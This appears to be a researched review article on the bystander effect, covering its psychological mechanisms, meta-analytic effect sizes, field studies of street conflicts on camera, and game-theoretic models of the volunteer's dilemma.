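In an experiment published in 1976, Latané and Darley separated these mechanisms by controlling who could see whom. Latané and Nida describe it in their 1981 review. Participants witnessed a staged emergency from separate rooms connected by television cameras and monitors. Some believed they were the only witness. Others knew of a second witness but could neither see him nor be seen, which left only diffusion of responsibility. Participants with a monitor but no camera could watch the other witness doing nothing, which added pluralistic ignorance (Latané and Nida call this channel social influence). Participants with a camera but no monitor knew the other witness could watch them, which added evaluation apprehension instead. The rest had both a camera and a monitor, so all three mechanisms could operate.

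Participants helped less when they knew of another witness, even less when they could either see that witness or be seen, and least when they could both see and be seen. The camera alone reduced helping even though these participants could not see the other witness. This is consistent with *Audience effects*, an article on how people behave under observation, which reports that people react strongly when told that someone is watching over a video link, even if they cannot see the watcher.

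Pooled experiments give a better idea of how much visibility matters than any single one. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed the studies in Latané and Nida's 1981 review, separating those in which bystanders only knew of one another from those in which they could see or talk to one another. In both sets of studies, about 80 percent of people helped when they were alone. For groups, Stalder averaged the probability that at least one person helps. Latané and Nida had estimated these group probabilities from individual ones, so their calculation can be reversed. For separated pairs, Stalder's average of 87 percent implies an individual probability of about 64 percent (1 − √0.13). For a participant in contact with a supposed second bystander, his average of 68 percent implies about 43 percent.

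Knowing of another bystander therefore lowered a person's chance of helping by about 16 percentage points, and contact with that bystander lowered it by about 21 more. These figures are rough because converting averages in this way makes both individual probabilities slightly too low, and Stalder warns that the two sets of studies may differ in other respects. The other bystander in the contact studies was also often a confederate told to ignore the emergency, who is more misleading than an ordinary stranger.

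Nida considers diffusion of responsibility the most powerful of the three mechanisms. The pooled figures are not enough to test this, because the 21 points combine the effects of pluralistic ignorance and evaluation apprehension. They do suggest that separating observers removes a large part of the bystander effect but leaves a substantial part.

### When an audience increases helping

People want approval as well as fearing disapproval, so an audience could make them more helpful. Marco van Bommel and colleagues tested this in 2012 on an internet forum where users posted requests for help. In the experiment that The Psychologist describes, just over a hundred participants saw a forum that seemed either busy or quiet. Some had a webcam on their computer. The experimenters asked them to check that its indicator light was on, but said they would not use the camera until a later task.

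Without a webcam, people wrote fewer replies on the busy forum than on the quiet one, the usual bystander effect, but with a webcam they wrote more. Nobody was watching them in either case, so the webcam's light seems to have reminded them how they might look to others.

An older theory explains part of this. Wegner and Schaefer (1978), in *The Concentration of Responsibility*, proposed that people in a larger group of bystanders help less because they are less aware of themselves. A webcam that restored self-awareness would then cancel the effect of the crowd, but it would not obviously make people more helpful in a crowd than on a quiet forum. To help more in the crowd, they probably have to feel that a bigger audience means more credit. In Ng and Clifton's model, more onlookers can only discourage people from helping, because a larger audience increases the risk of disapproval but never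 the pleasure of approval.

There was also little doubt on the forum about what a good person would do, since users were openly asking for help. Stalder cites a 1982 study by Gibbons and Wicklund in which focusing people's attention on themselves increased helping only when the situation clearly called for it. An accountability cue may therefore have little effect on a person who sees smoke but can't tell whether it means a fire, and might even make him more careful not to embarrass himself. The same cue should push him toward helping when a woman is calling for an ambulance.

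Later work by the same group looked at people who were less inhibited. Van Bommel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who first recalled a time they had acted without inhibition helped more, and more quickly, even with bystanders present. They then ran their own study with 120 visitors to four Amsterdam bars. An experimenter knocked over a canister of 20 breathalyzer mouthpieces in front of each visitor, who was sitting either alone or across from two men who glanced up and went back to their questionnaires. About 74 percent of the visitors who were alone helped pick up the mouthpieces, compared with 58 percent of those with company. Among those who helped, visitors with company picked up about three fewer than those who were alone.

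Alcohol affected how quickly people helped, but not whether they helped or how much. Helpers who had drunk more started about a second and a half sooner when others were present. Relatively sober helpers started about a second and a half later, although that difference could be due to chance. The visitors chose how much to drink, so those who drank more may have been more outgoing to begin with, and most people in the sample had drunk very little. The experiment is modest evidence that inhibition slows helping when others are present, and weaker evidence that removing inhibition gets more people to help.

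### Three engineers and one odd reading

Suppose three engineers at a chemical plant see the same odd pressure reading. Each privately thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the fault is real and not just a broken sensor. If she were alone, each would call the control room whenever she thought the chance of a real fault was above 30 percent.

If they sit together, each looks at the other two, who seem calm. Suppose she assumes that a colleague would look worried half the time if the fault were real and one time in ten if it were not. The probability that both look calm is then 0.25 (0.5²) if the fault is real and 0.81 (0.9²) if the sensor is broken, so by Bayes' rule her estimate of the probability of a real fault falls from 40 percent to about 17. She does not call, and neither do the others, who have reasoned the same way. Her arithmetic is correct, but she overlooks that her colleagues,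 like her, are hiding their worry while they study the others' faces. If she realized that they would show alarm only 15 percent of the time even with a real fault, the same calm faces would lower her estimate only to about 37 percent, and she would call.

Evaluation apprehension would leave her estimate at 40 percent but make her want more certainty before calling. With two colleagues watching, she might want to be 50 percent sure before risking a false alarm. Under diffusion of responsibility, she thinks that somebody should call, but that it could just as well be one of the other two. Her estimate and her fear of embarrassment stay the same.

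| Mechanism | Sitting together | Sitting apart | Writing down a judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Calm faces lower each estimate | No effect, because there are no faces to misread | No effect on what each writes, and comparing notes reveals the shared worry |
| Evaluation apprehension | Strong, because colleagues would witness a false alarm | Weak, unless the call goes out to everyone | Weaker, because everyone has to commit, but signed notes can still embarrass |
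| Diffusion of responsibility | Any of the three could call | Any of the three could call | Any of the three could still call |

Moving the engineers to separate offices would therefore protect their judgment but would prevent them from comparing what they know. Writing their judgments down would let them compare without losing that protection, as long as each engineer finishes hers before seeing the others'. Reading the notes aloud would also make the worry common knowledge, so that each engineer knows the others are worried and knows that they know she is too.

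The notes alone would not get anyone to make a phone call. Three engineers could each write "possibly a real fault, someone should check," read one another's notes with relief, and go back to work. To prevent that, their supervisor would also have to name one engineer to make the call.

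## How large the effect is, and whether more observers mean less help

In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the first decade or so of experiments on the bystander effect. Barleben and O'Mahony report that people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of the review's 56 comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, 48 or more would favor people who were alone in only about one in 40 million such reviews. The effect is also large enough to matter in practice, since a person's probability of helping fell from about 75 percent when alone to just under 53 percent in a group.

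In the same experiments, Stalder found that an individual's probability of helping fell as the number of observers rose. The correlation (where −1 is a perfectly steady decline and 0 is no relationship) was −0.53 in experiments that kept observers apart, −0.39 when participants were in contact with supposed bystanders, and −0.52 when they were in contact with other real participants. These correlations include people who were alone, so part of the decline comes from the step from one observer to two.

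In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) published the first modern meta-analysis of this research. They combined 105 independent effect sizes from studies between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants, and found an overall effect of g = −0.35. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, this means that about 64 percent of people who are alone are more helpful than the average person with others present. If the presence of others made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

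Under a standard conversion, a g of −0.35 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53. If 75 percent of people would help when alone, about 61 percent would help with others present, a smaller drop than in the 1981 review. The difference may be because Fischer and colleagues had three more decades of research and included dangerous emergencies in which the presence of other people did not reduce helping.

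### What the average hides

Fischer and colleagues calculated their average with a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every experiment measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. The model weights each experiment by its precision, which depends mostly on its size. With 7,700 participants, half alone and half with others, the margin of error around −0.35 would be only about 0.04 in either direction.

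The assumption of one true effect is hard to believe, because Fischer and colleagues found that the effect varied with the situation. It was weaker when people perceived danger, when a perpetrator was present and when the cost of helping was physical. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, when they were all men, and when they were ordinary participants rather than passive confederates or virtual bystanders. An average that includes many passive confederates therefore probably exaggerates how much ordinary bystanders discourage one another from helping.

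A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between situations and estimates how much it varies. If, for illustration, true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of −0.35, about 95 percent of situations would have an effect between −0.94 and +0.24. In roughly one situation in eight, the presence of others would make people more helpful. Allowing for this variation would hardly change the average. Even a precise average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular situation, such as on a station platform or in a control room.

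### Publication bias and replication

If journals prefer striking results, small experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished, and the published average will be too large. The bystander literature contains few tests for this bias. Journals did publish some experiments that found the opposite effect, which account for the remaining eight comparisons in the 1981 review.

Stalder's reanalysis contains weak evidence of publication bias. When Latané and Nida gave every comparison equal weight, victims were slightly more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group. Weighting the comparisons by sample size removed or slightly reversed that difference. Groups therefore did better relative to lone bystanders in larger experiments than in smaller ones, which is the pattern that publication bias tends to produce. However, the larger experiments may have used different emergencies,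 and the evidence concerns group probability, not the individual probability that defines the bystander effect.

The 2011 meta-analysis still seems to be the most recent one on the bystander effect. *To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour?* is much larger, with 286 effects and 46,705 participants, but it covers every kind of situation that encourages or discourages helping, so it does not give a newer estimate of how the number of bystanders affects helping.

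Direct replications are also scarce. Schwartz and Clausen came close to one when they repeated the seizure experiment, and they found the slowdown in women but not in men. Most later studies are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 2005 experiment by Mark Levine and colleagues as a key conceptual replication. In it, Manchester United fans were more likely to help an injured jogger who wore their team's shirt than one who wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. The experimenters varied the shirt, not the number of onlookers, so the result isn't evidence for or against the bystander effect. Barleben and O'Mahony nonetheless judge the effect robust. The evidence supports them on its direction, but its typical size is much less certain.

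*Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* (Dolan, 2026) describes a registered report by Ryuji Oguni and colleagues, which means a journal agreed to publish the study before anyone knew the results. The researchers gave each of 867 people in Japan ten points, worth real money, and let them give five to someone who had none. One gift was enough, and any further gifts were wasted. People gave less often when there were three potential helpers than when they were the only one, and less often still when there were five. Participants who had first written about a time they felt grateful gave more overall, but their giving fell by just as much when there were more potential helpers.

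The drop is hard to attribute to pluralistic ignorance or evaluation apprehension, because participants couldn't see each other and there was no ambiguous emergency to misread. It doesn't necessarily reflect a weaker sense of duty either. Game theorists have shown in models of group size that holding back can be a sensible gamble when a second gift does no good. Each participant also answered for all three group sizes, which made the comparison obvious.

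*The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 401 people said they would be less likely to help a social robot in trouble if others were present. The second, with 616 people, used videos and added a human victim. Bystanders reduced the intention to help the robot and the human by similar amounts. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objects that both experiments took place online, that women outnumbered men by more than two to one, and that psychology students in the second may have recognized the effect. The first objection is the most serious, because what people say they would do in an imagined situation is only a rough guide to how they would act in a real one.

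Experiments on actual behavior suggest that the effect is widespread but uneven. Plötner, Over and colleagues (2015), in *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, found that five-year-olds nearly always helped an experimenter when they were alone and helped significantly less when other bystanders could help. The children did not help less when a barrier blocked the other bystanders. This matches Bickman's result with college women and a bystander in another building. The children's behavior also makes it unlikely that the effect depends on adult worries about legal trouble or professional embarrassment.

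*The bystander effect in everyday non-emergency situations* describes a field experiment in which a cardboard box of shopping burst open outside a supermarket. Women helped less when other people were present, but men did not, a difference the paper attributes to gender roles. Together with Schwartz and Clausen's result, this finding gives reason to doubt that the effect is the same size for everyone.

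### Danger

Most early experiments used accidents, illnesses and minor mishaps, although a stabbing had inspired them. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the effect also occurs in violent and dangerous emergencies.

*The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an experiment in which 86 participants believed they were watching a live video feed of strangers meeting in the next room. Their task, they thought, was to observe how men and women flirt. Two meetings passed uneventfully. In the third, the man grew aggressive and finally violent toward the woman. Both were actors on a recording. Some participants saw a huge man and others a scrawny one, which changed how much danger the woman seemed to be in. Half the participants watched alone. The others sat with a confederate who, when the trouble began, shrugged and said that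 he or she did not want to get involved.

When the attacker was scrawny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those with company. When he was huge, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the bystander effect shrinks when danger is high. Helping dropped by 44 percentage points in the less dangerous case and by 4 in the dangerous one, and the difference between these drops is about twice its standard error. But the experiment does not establish that the effect disappears, because with only about 21 people in each condition, the true drop in the dangerous case could be as large as about 30 points.

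Mechanisms other than diffusion of responsibility may help explain the 6 percent figure. The confederate had openly refused to help, so these participants could not have been counting on the person beside them. They may have taken the refusal as a sign that the fight was not serious or that staying out of it was acceptable, and they may have worried about looking foolish to someone who had just decided to do nothing. Any of these would have reduced helping even if participants did not believe that somebody else would step in.

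Fischer and colleagues' meta-analysis uses the arousal-cost-reward model to explain the role of danger. In this model, people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated, and help in order to relieve that agitation. *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency* (Solomon, Solomon and Stone, 1978) provides some support for the claim about recognition. In one field study and three laboratory studies, people helped less, and the number of bystanders mattered more, when the emergency was ambiguous.

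The staged assault fits the model less well. Slightly fewer of the people who were alone went to help when the attacker was huge, whereas more should have if danger made people more helpful in general. For people on their own, the greater need and the greater risk of injury may have canceled out. A bystander can reduce that risk by standing alongside the helper, although the confederate in this experiment had made it clear that he or she would not. Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013), in *The Positive Bystander Effect*, later reported that even passive bystanders increased helping when the helper expected serious negative consequences.

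Danger also matters outside the laboratory. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Marie Lindegaard and colleagues describe coding street-camera recordings of public conflicts second by second. A bystander was 19 times more likely to intervene when the people in conflict were showing aggression than when they were not. The number of bystanders did not change the effect of danger. Escalation from gestures to punches, or from punches to kicking someone on the ground, made no further difference, which is more consistent with an explanation based on clarity than with one in which helping rises steadily with the threat.

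### Friends, strangers and shared groups

The effect is weaker among people who know one another, consistent with Latané and Rodin's experimental finding that friends held each other back less than strangers did. In *The responsive bystander*, Levine and Crowther (2008) looked for cases in which adding bystanders makes each one more willing to act.

In Levine and Crowther's first experiment, which used a scene of street violence, adding bystanders made people less willing to intervene if the others were strangers and more willing if they were friends. In the second, a larger group encouraged intervention when participants were thinking of themselves as men or women and shared that category with the other bystanders and the victim. In the third, participants were in a room together. Women were more willing to help a female victim when there were more women in the group, but adding men did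 not have that effect on men. Women became less willing to intervene as the number of men around them grew, whereas men became more willing as the number of women grew. Levine and Crowther found the same pattern in a fourth experiment that measured actual helping.

They conclude that larger groups do not automatically produce the bystander effect. Their evidence is enough to show that an extra person doesn't always lower everyone's willingness to help. It is harder to judge how often the effect reverses in real life, because the first three experiments measured what people said they would do, and people like to think well of themselves in front of their friends.

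The two experiments on friends may also have had different results because the victims needed different kinds of help. The woman who seemed to have hurt her foot in the next room needed one person to open a door, and a second man added little. Someone stepping between two people in a fight is much safer with three friends behind him. Knowing the other bystanders can therefore make their reactions easier to read and their support more dependable, but only dependable support gives a person a reason to prefer a larger group to being alone.

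### From one observer's chance to the victim's

If observers decide independently, so that knowing what one did reveals nothing about the rest, group probability follows from individual probability. Suppose that each of *n* observers has a probability *p* of helping. One observer fails to help with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one helps is therefore

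P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The seizure experiment suits this formula unusually well because the students could not influence one another. Each "group" had only one real member, so the group figures below are calculated rather than observed.

| Observers, including the student | Individual probability by the end of the fit | Group probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

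Each student's chance of helping fell by almost two thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help stayed about the same. Five observers would match one who helps 85 percent of the time if each had a 32 percent chance of helping, and the students' rate was within one percentage point of that.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The helping rate among students who thought four others were listening could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 58 percent, and for that range the formula gives a 50 to 99 percent chance that at least one of five observers helps. The victim would also have waited longer with five observers. Darley and Latané estimated that 45 seconds into the fit, he had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance of help from the larger group. In a seizure or a fire, that delay could matter more than the final chance of getting help.

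Stalder made the same comparison across the experiments in the 1981 review. In that review, Latané and Nida had found no significant difference between lone bystanders and groups whose members were separated, but they had mistakenly divided the sum of 24 helping rates for lone bystanders by 23. Correcting the mistake lowers the lone bystanders' average from 84 to 82 percent, compared with 89 percent for the groups, and makes the difference statistically significant. Nida confirmed the correction.

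Results for real groups whose members could see or talk to each other look quite different.

| Observers | Separated (calculated) | Face to face (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 84% | no data |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |

The figures are average chances that at least one person helped. Those for three or more observers come from only three to five results each. People who were alone helped at different rates in the two columns, so the emergencies must have differed as well. When observers were separated, the victim's chance of getting help rose with their number (a correlation of 0.34). When observers were face to face, that chance was almost unrelated to group size (−0.05), although on average the victim was more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group.

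Stalder concludes that diffusion of responsibility alone may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more potential helpers. He also suggests that people who know others are present but cannot see them may feel more pressure to meet the general expectation that people help. Separated groups outdid lone bystanders by the widest margin, 43 percentage points, in an experiment whose participants were members of social-service organizations.

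Larger groups are safer if observers act independently, but the calculated figures for separated observers assume this independence, so they cannot confirm it. Better evidence comes from requests for help by email and on the internet. Stalder analyzed three such studies, two of which used real groups of recipients. In all three, as the number of recipients grew, each recipient was less likely to reply, but the sender was more likely to get at least one reply.

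### When observers can see one another

In the smoke-filled room experiment, 75 percent of students who were alone reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, independently of one another, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 38 percent of groups reported it, the rate expected if each student had about a 15 percent chance of doing so.

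That 15 percent is hard to interpret because students in the same room do not have separate, fixed probabilities. One student's alarm or calm affects how the others read the smoke, so their decisions are correlated and the group loses some of the benefit of several independent chances.

Suppose five people watch something ambiguous. In half of such groups, somebody looks alarmed early and each person has a 60 percent chance of acting. In the other half, everyone looks calm and each person has a 2 percent chance. The average individual probability is 31 percent, the same as for the students who thought four others were listening to the seizure. If all five acted independently, the formula would give an 84 percent chance that at least one of them acts. But someone acts in 99 percent of the alarmed groups and about 10 percent of the calm ones, so the actual chance is 54 percent. If everyone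 in a group always did the same thing, five observers would be no more likely to produce help than one.

Observers can also make one another's help unnecessary. Once one student reports the smoke, the other two have no reason to, so counting how many people in a real group acted would underestimate how likely each person was to help. Latané and Nida avoided this by estimating that likelihood from the share of groups in which anybody helped, but their method still assumes that group members act independently.

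The judgments of separated observers can be correlated too, because keeping people apart prevents them from copying one another's mistakes but does not give them different evidence. Five neighbors behind closed windows may all hear the same muffled scream, and if it sounds like a quarrel to one of them, it probably does to the rest.

### Street conflicts on camera

Laboratory groups are small, and experimenters cannot ethically stage serious violence. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) instead used recordings from public surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Lancaster in England, and Cape Town. Camera operators had instructions to record any conflict, from an animated disagreement to a serious assault. From 1,225 clips, the researchers selected 219 that showed an entire conflict between at least two people, were clear enough to analyze, and had no police or paramedics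 present at the start.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened, by gesturing for calm, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, comforting a victim or giving practical help. The three cities did not differ significantly, even though people in Cape Town feel considerably less safe in public.

Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). If the intervention rate is 90.9 percent, the odds are 10 to 1. Adding one bystander raises them to 11 to 1, or 91.7 percent, and adding ten instead raises them to about 26 to 1, or 96 percent. Only about 20 clips showed no intervention, so the estimate depends on few such cases.

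The study is correlational, and conflicts that draw a crowd may differ from those that do not. Philpot and colleagues adjusted for how long each conflict lasted, but a fight on a busy street may also be easier to see or involve people who came with more friends. They counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including the opponents' friends. A friend who pulls someone out of a fight is helping, but his situation differs from that of the anonymous onlookers in the newspaper story about Genovese.

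All of the conflicts were also visible enough for a camera operator to notice, and most happened in nightlife and business districts where many people had probably been drinking. Incidents that happen behind a door, or that look harmless until it is too late, would not appear in the sample. The study also deliberately excluded robberies and traffic accidents.

The researchers defined intervention broadly, counting even a single calming gesture, whether or not it worked. Consoling a victim did little to inflate the figure, because it was the only form of help in just one of 85 clips the researchers checked. The recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who only shouted or threatened to call the police. Earlier studies of real violence found much lower rates. Philpot and colleagues cite one based on official case files, in which bystanders tried to mediate in about 11 percent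 of incidents, and observations of barroom assaults, in which the rates ranged from 26 to 40 percent. They argue that written records leave out, and on-the-spot observers miss, a lot of what happens in a chaotic fight. That is plausible, but differences in what each study counted as help and as a conflict probably explain part of the gap.

InPsych's *Will someone help?* (2019) reported Philpot and colleagues' result as showing that more bystanders make it more likely "that an individual will intervene." But the study measured whether anyone intervened, not whether a given individual did. Philpot and colleagues explicitly say that they did not test whether a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, makes the compatible claims that the bystander effect is among the most replicated findings in the social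 sciences and that filmed groups are far from passive.

Just under four of every 16 bystanders in the street conflicts intervened, or about 23 percent, and the victim nearly always got help. If every bystander had acted independently with a 23 percent chance of intervening, whatever the size of the crowd, each extra person would have multiplied the odds of help by at least 1.30, or 1/(1 − 0.23). The observed figure is 1.10, and the top of its confidence interval is 1.18. People may therefore have been less willing to intervene in larger crowds, as the bystander effect predicts. They may also have followed one another's lead, or some conflicts may have invited intervention much more than others. Either would also weaken the relationship between crowd size and the odds of help.

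To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how the same people would have behaved at the same fight with nobody else around. The Collective Bystander project that CORDIS describes will combine 4,000 recordings from Cape Town and Amsterdam with virtual reality experiments. In virtual reality, researchers can stage a convincing fight and change only the size of the crowd.

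## The volunteer's dilemma and rational waiting

In the experiments that Stalder pooled, bystanders who could not see one another held back, but not enough to leave the victim worse off than with a lone bystander. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised a game in which bystanders hold back enough to leave the victim worse off. He linked the game to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985), but his players need not feel any less responsible when others are there. They understand the situation perfectly and have no reason to fear embarrassment. Each makes the best choice available, given what the others are likely to do.

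### One phone call and several tenants

Suppose the boiler fails in an apartment building, and one call to the landlord will get it repaired. Each of the *n* tenants gains *b* if at least one of them calls. Anyone who calls loses *c* in time and irritation, where *c* is less than *b*. The tenants decide at the same time, without talking to one another.

A tenant who lives alone calls, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. If she has neighbors, she should call only if none of them will, since otherwise she gets *b* without losing *c*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does.

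The game has *n* equilibria (combinations of choices that no player would want to change on her own) in which exactly one tenant calls. Any of these would work well for the tenants, but Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually can't reach them without coordination, since nothing singles out one tenant as the caller. For interchangeable tenants who cannot talk, the usual prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each calls with the same probability *p*.

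A tenant will leave her decision to chance only if calling and not calling are equally good for her. Calling gives her *b* − *c* for certain. Not calling gives her *b* unless all *n* − 1 of her neighbors also fail to call, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The two are equal when

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

Subtracting *b* from both sides and dividing by −*b* leaves (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so each tenant calls with probability

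p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody calls if all *n* tenants hold back, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If calling costs a fifth of what the repair is worth to each tenant (*c*/*b* = 0.2), the formulas give these results:

| Tenants | Each one calls | Nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The building is therefore more likely to stay cold when more people live in it, even though any of them could fix the problem and all of them want it fixed. However many neighbors a tenant has, the chance that none of them calls must equal *c*/*b*, or 0.2, because she would call if it were higher and wait if it were lower. The chance that nobody in the building calls is 0.2 multiplied by the chance that she doesn't call either, and her chance of not calling rises from 0.2 with two tenants to 0.84 with ten.

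The tenants also gain nothing from having one another. Each gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if she always made the call herself. Diekmann's game is an exact case of a conclusion by the economist Mancur Olson, quoted in *Let George Do It*. Olson wrote in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to obtain even a minimal amount of something that would benefit all its members.

When the game is applied to an emergency, *b* has to represent how much a bystander values the victim's safety. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, points out that this requires two strong assumptions: that bystanders help because they care what happens to the victim, and that each realizes the others care too and tries to anticipate what they will do. In the game, *b* does not shrink as the crowd grows, so a bystander among ten cares as much about the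 victim as she would alone and holds back only because someone else may help.

### Do larger groups fail more often?

The equilibrium predicts that as group size increases, each player will volunteer less often and groups will end up without a volunteer more often. Only the first prediction holds up well in the laboratory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so the benefit of having a volunteer was 0.8 and *c*/*b* was 0.25. Each player volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often.

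*Application*, a chapter that reanalyzes their data, fits a model in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, most often when the two options are nearly equal. The table compares the model's fitted volunteering rates with the equilibrium rates and shows the chance that no one volunteers at each rate.

| Group size | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, fitted | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
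|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Mistakes pull each player's rate of volunteering toward 50 percent. In a pair, this lowers the rate slightly below the equilibrium prediction. In a group of 12, it raises the rate by only 8 percentage points, but across 12 players that cuts the chance that no one volunteers by two thirds. Individual players also differed from one another more than this model allows, so mistakes are not the whole explanation. Some may have enjoyed volunteering for its own sake, and some may have disliked volunteering when another player had already done enough.

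Axel Franzen had reported a similar pattern in 1995. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2017), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, list his experiment as one of several in which individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but the group was no less likely to get a volunteer. According to Campos-Mercade, Franzen's players also volunteered more overall than the equilibrium predicts. Campos-Mercade cites two later experiments with groups of up to 300, in which group size stopped affecting people's behavior once the groups were very large. If each person has even a one-in-ten chance of volunteering, regardless of group size, a group of 100 will lack a volunteer only about 3 times in 100,000.

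Fromell and colleagues tested this with gifts of money. Seven people with £10 each could give some of it to an eighth who had nothing. In one version, the computer picked one of the seven at random and carried out that person's decision, so nobody could rely on anyone else. In the other, it picked at random among those who had chosen to give, so the recipient got nothing only if all seven refused. Forty-four percent chose to give in the first version and 33 percent in the second, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. If each of the seven has a 33 percent chance of giving, the recipient would get something about 94 percent of the time in the second version, compared with 44 percent in the first. Those who gave gave about the same amount in both.

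### Caring less, or counting on someone else

When individuals help less in the presence of others, they may care less, or they may care just as much but wait in the hope that someone else will help. A single yes-or-no decision cannot distinguish these explanations. Campos-Mercade separated them by letting people choose when to help.

In his experiment at the University of Copenhagen, a "victim" began with 20 points, worth real money, and lost one every second until somebody stepped in or no points were left. There were one, two or four bystanders, each with 24 points, and stepping in cost 4. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait if nobody else had helped. They knew exactly what the victim was losing, and they took part anonymously at separate computers, so neither pluralistic ignorance nor fear of looking foolish could have had much influence.

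| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Victims who got help | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| Average seconds until help | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

(The averages count victims who got no help as waiting 20 seconds, and the differences between them could be due to chance.)

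When more bystanders were present, most of the change was from helping at once to helping later. A bystander who stopped caring when others were present should instead have switched to never helping, because waiting loses the victim points and benefits the bystander only if someone else steps in. The share who never helped rose by only 10 percentage points between one bystander and four, and that rise is consistent with either explanation.

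Some choices fit neither explanation. A few bystanders in groups chose to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when giving up 4 points would save the victim at most 4. Campos-Mercade suggests that they did not want to think of themselves as people who would never help, and hoped somebody else would help first, as happened for most of them.

The second experiment in Campos-Mercade's *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020) is better evidence that people respond to how likely others are to help. He asked 378 people in Hamburg whether they would pay €3 out of €10 so that someone with nothing would receive €5. One payment was enough for the recipient to get the €5. He first recorded who paid when deciding alone, then put people into new pools of six and told each of them how many of the six had paid when alone.

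Among people who had paid when alone, about 85 percent paid again when they were the only decision-maker, whether most or few people in their pool were willing to pay. In pairs, 69 percent paid when few in their pool were willing, and 52 percent when most were. In groups of three, the figures were 60 and 40 percent. Group size was the same within each comparison, and only the other people's likely behavior differed. If participants had been following others' example, they would have paid more often in the willing pools.

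This doesn't rule out a loss of concern. Campos-Mercade acknowledges other experiments in which people in groups seem to care less about the recipient, regardless of what they expect others to do. Even in the pools with few willing payers, people paid less often in groups than alone. Fromell and colleagues, who asked participants what they expected others to give, found little evidence that free-riding explained the drop in their experiment. The safest reading is that counting on others is enough to produce a bystander effect but probably isn't the only cause outside the laboratory.

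### People who would never help

The basic game assumes that every player would act if alone. In the Copenhagen experiment, a quarter of bystanders would not, and most of those who refused to help when alone also refused in groups. Campos-Mercade puts the share who are never willing at about 30 percent. At that rate, a lone bystander would be unwilling 30 percent of the time, both members of a pair 9 percent, and all members of a group of four less than 1 percent. These figures are close to the shares of victims who got no help: 25, 7 and 2 percent.

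A few unwilling people do not change the group's overall equilibrium, because the willing act more often to compensate. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, a group of five still fails 13 percent of the time as long as at least a third of people are willing. A lone observer fails whenever he is unwilling, so one observer is better than five only if more than 87 percent of people would act alone.

Suppose 70 percent of people would help if they were alone. A lone observer then fails to help 30 percent of the time. The chance that no one helps is about 9 percent with two or three observers, 13 percent with five, and 17 percent with ten. Help is much more likely with a few observers than with one, but somewhat less likely with many than with a few. This may be why the results of studies that compare one bystander with a group so often don't fit the simple version of Diekmann's game.

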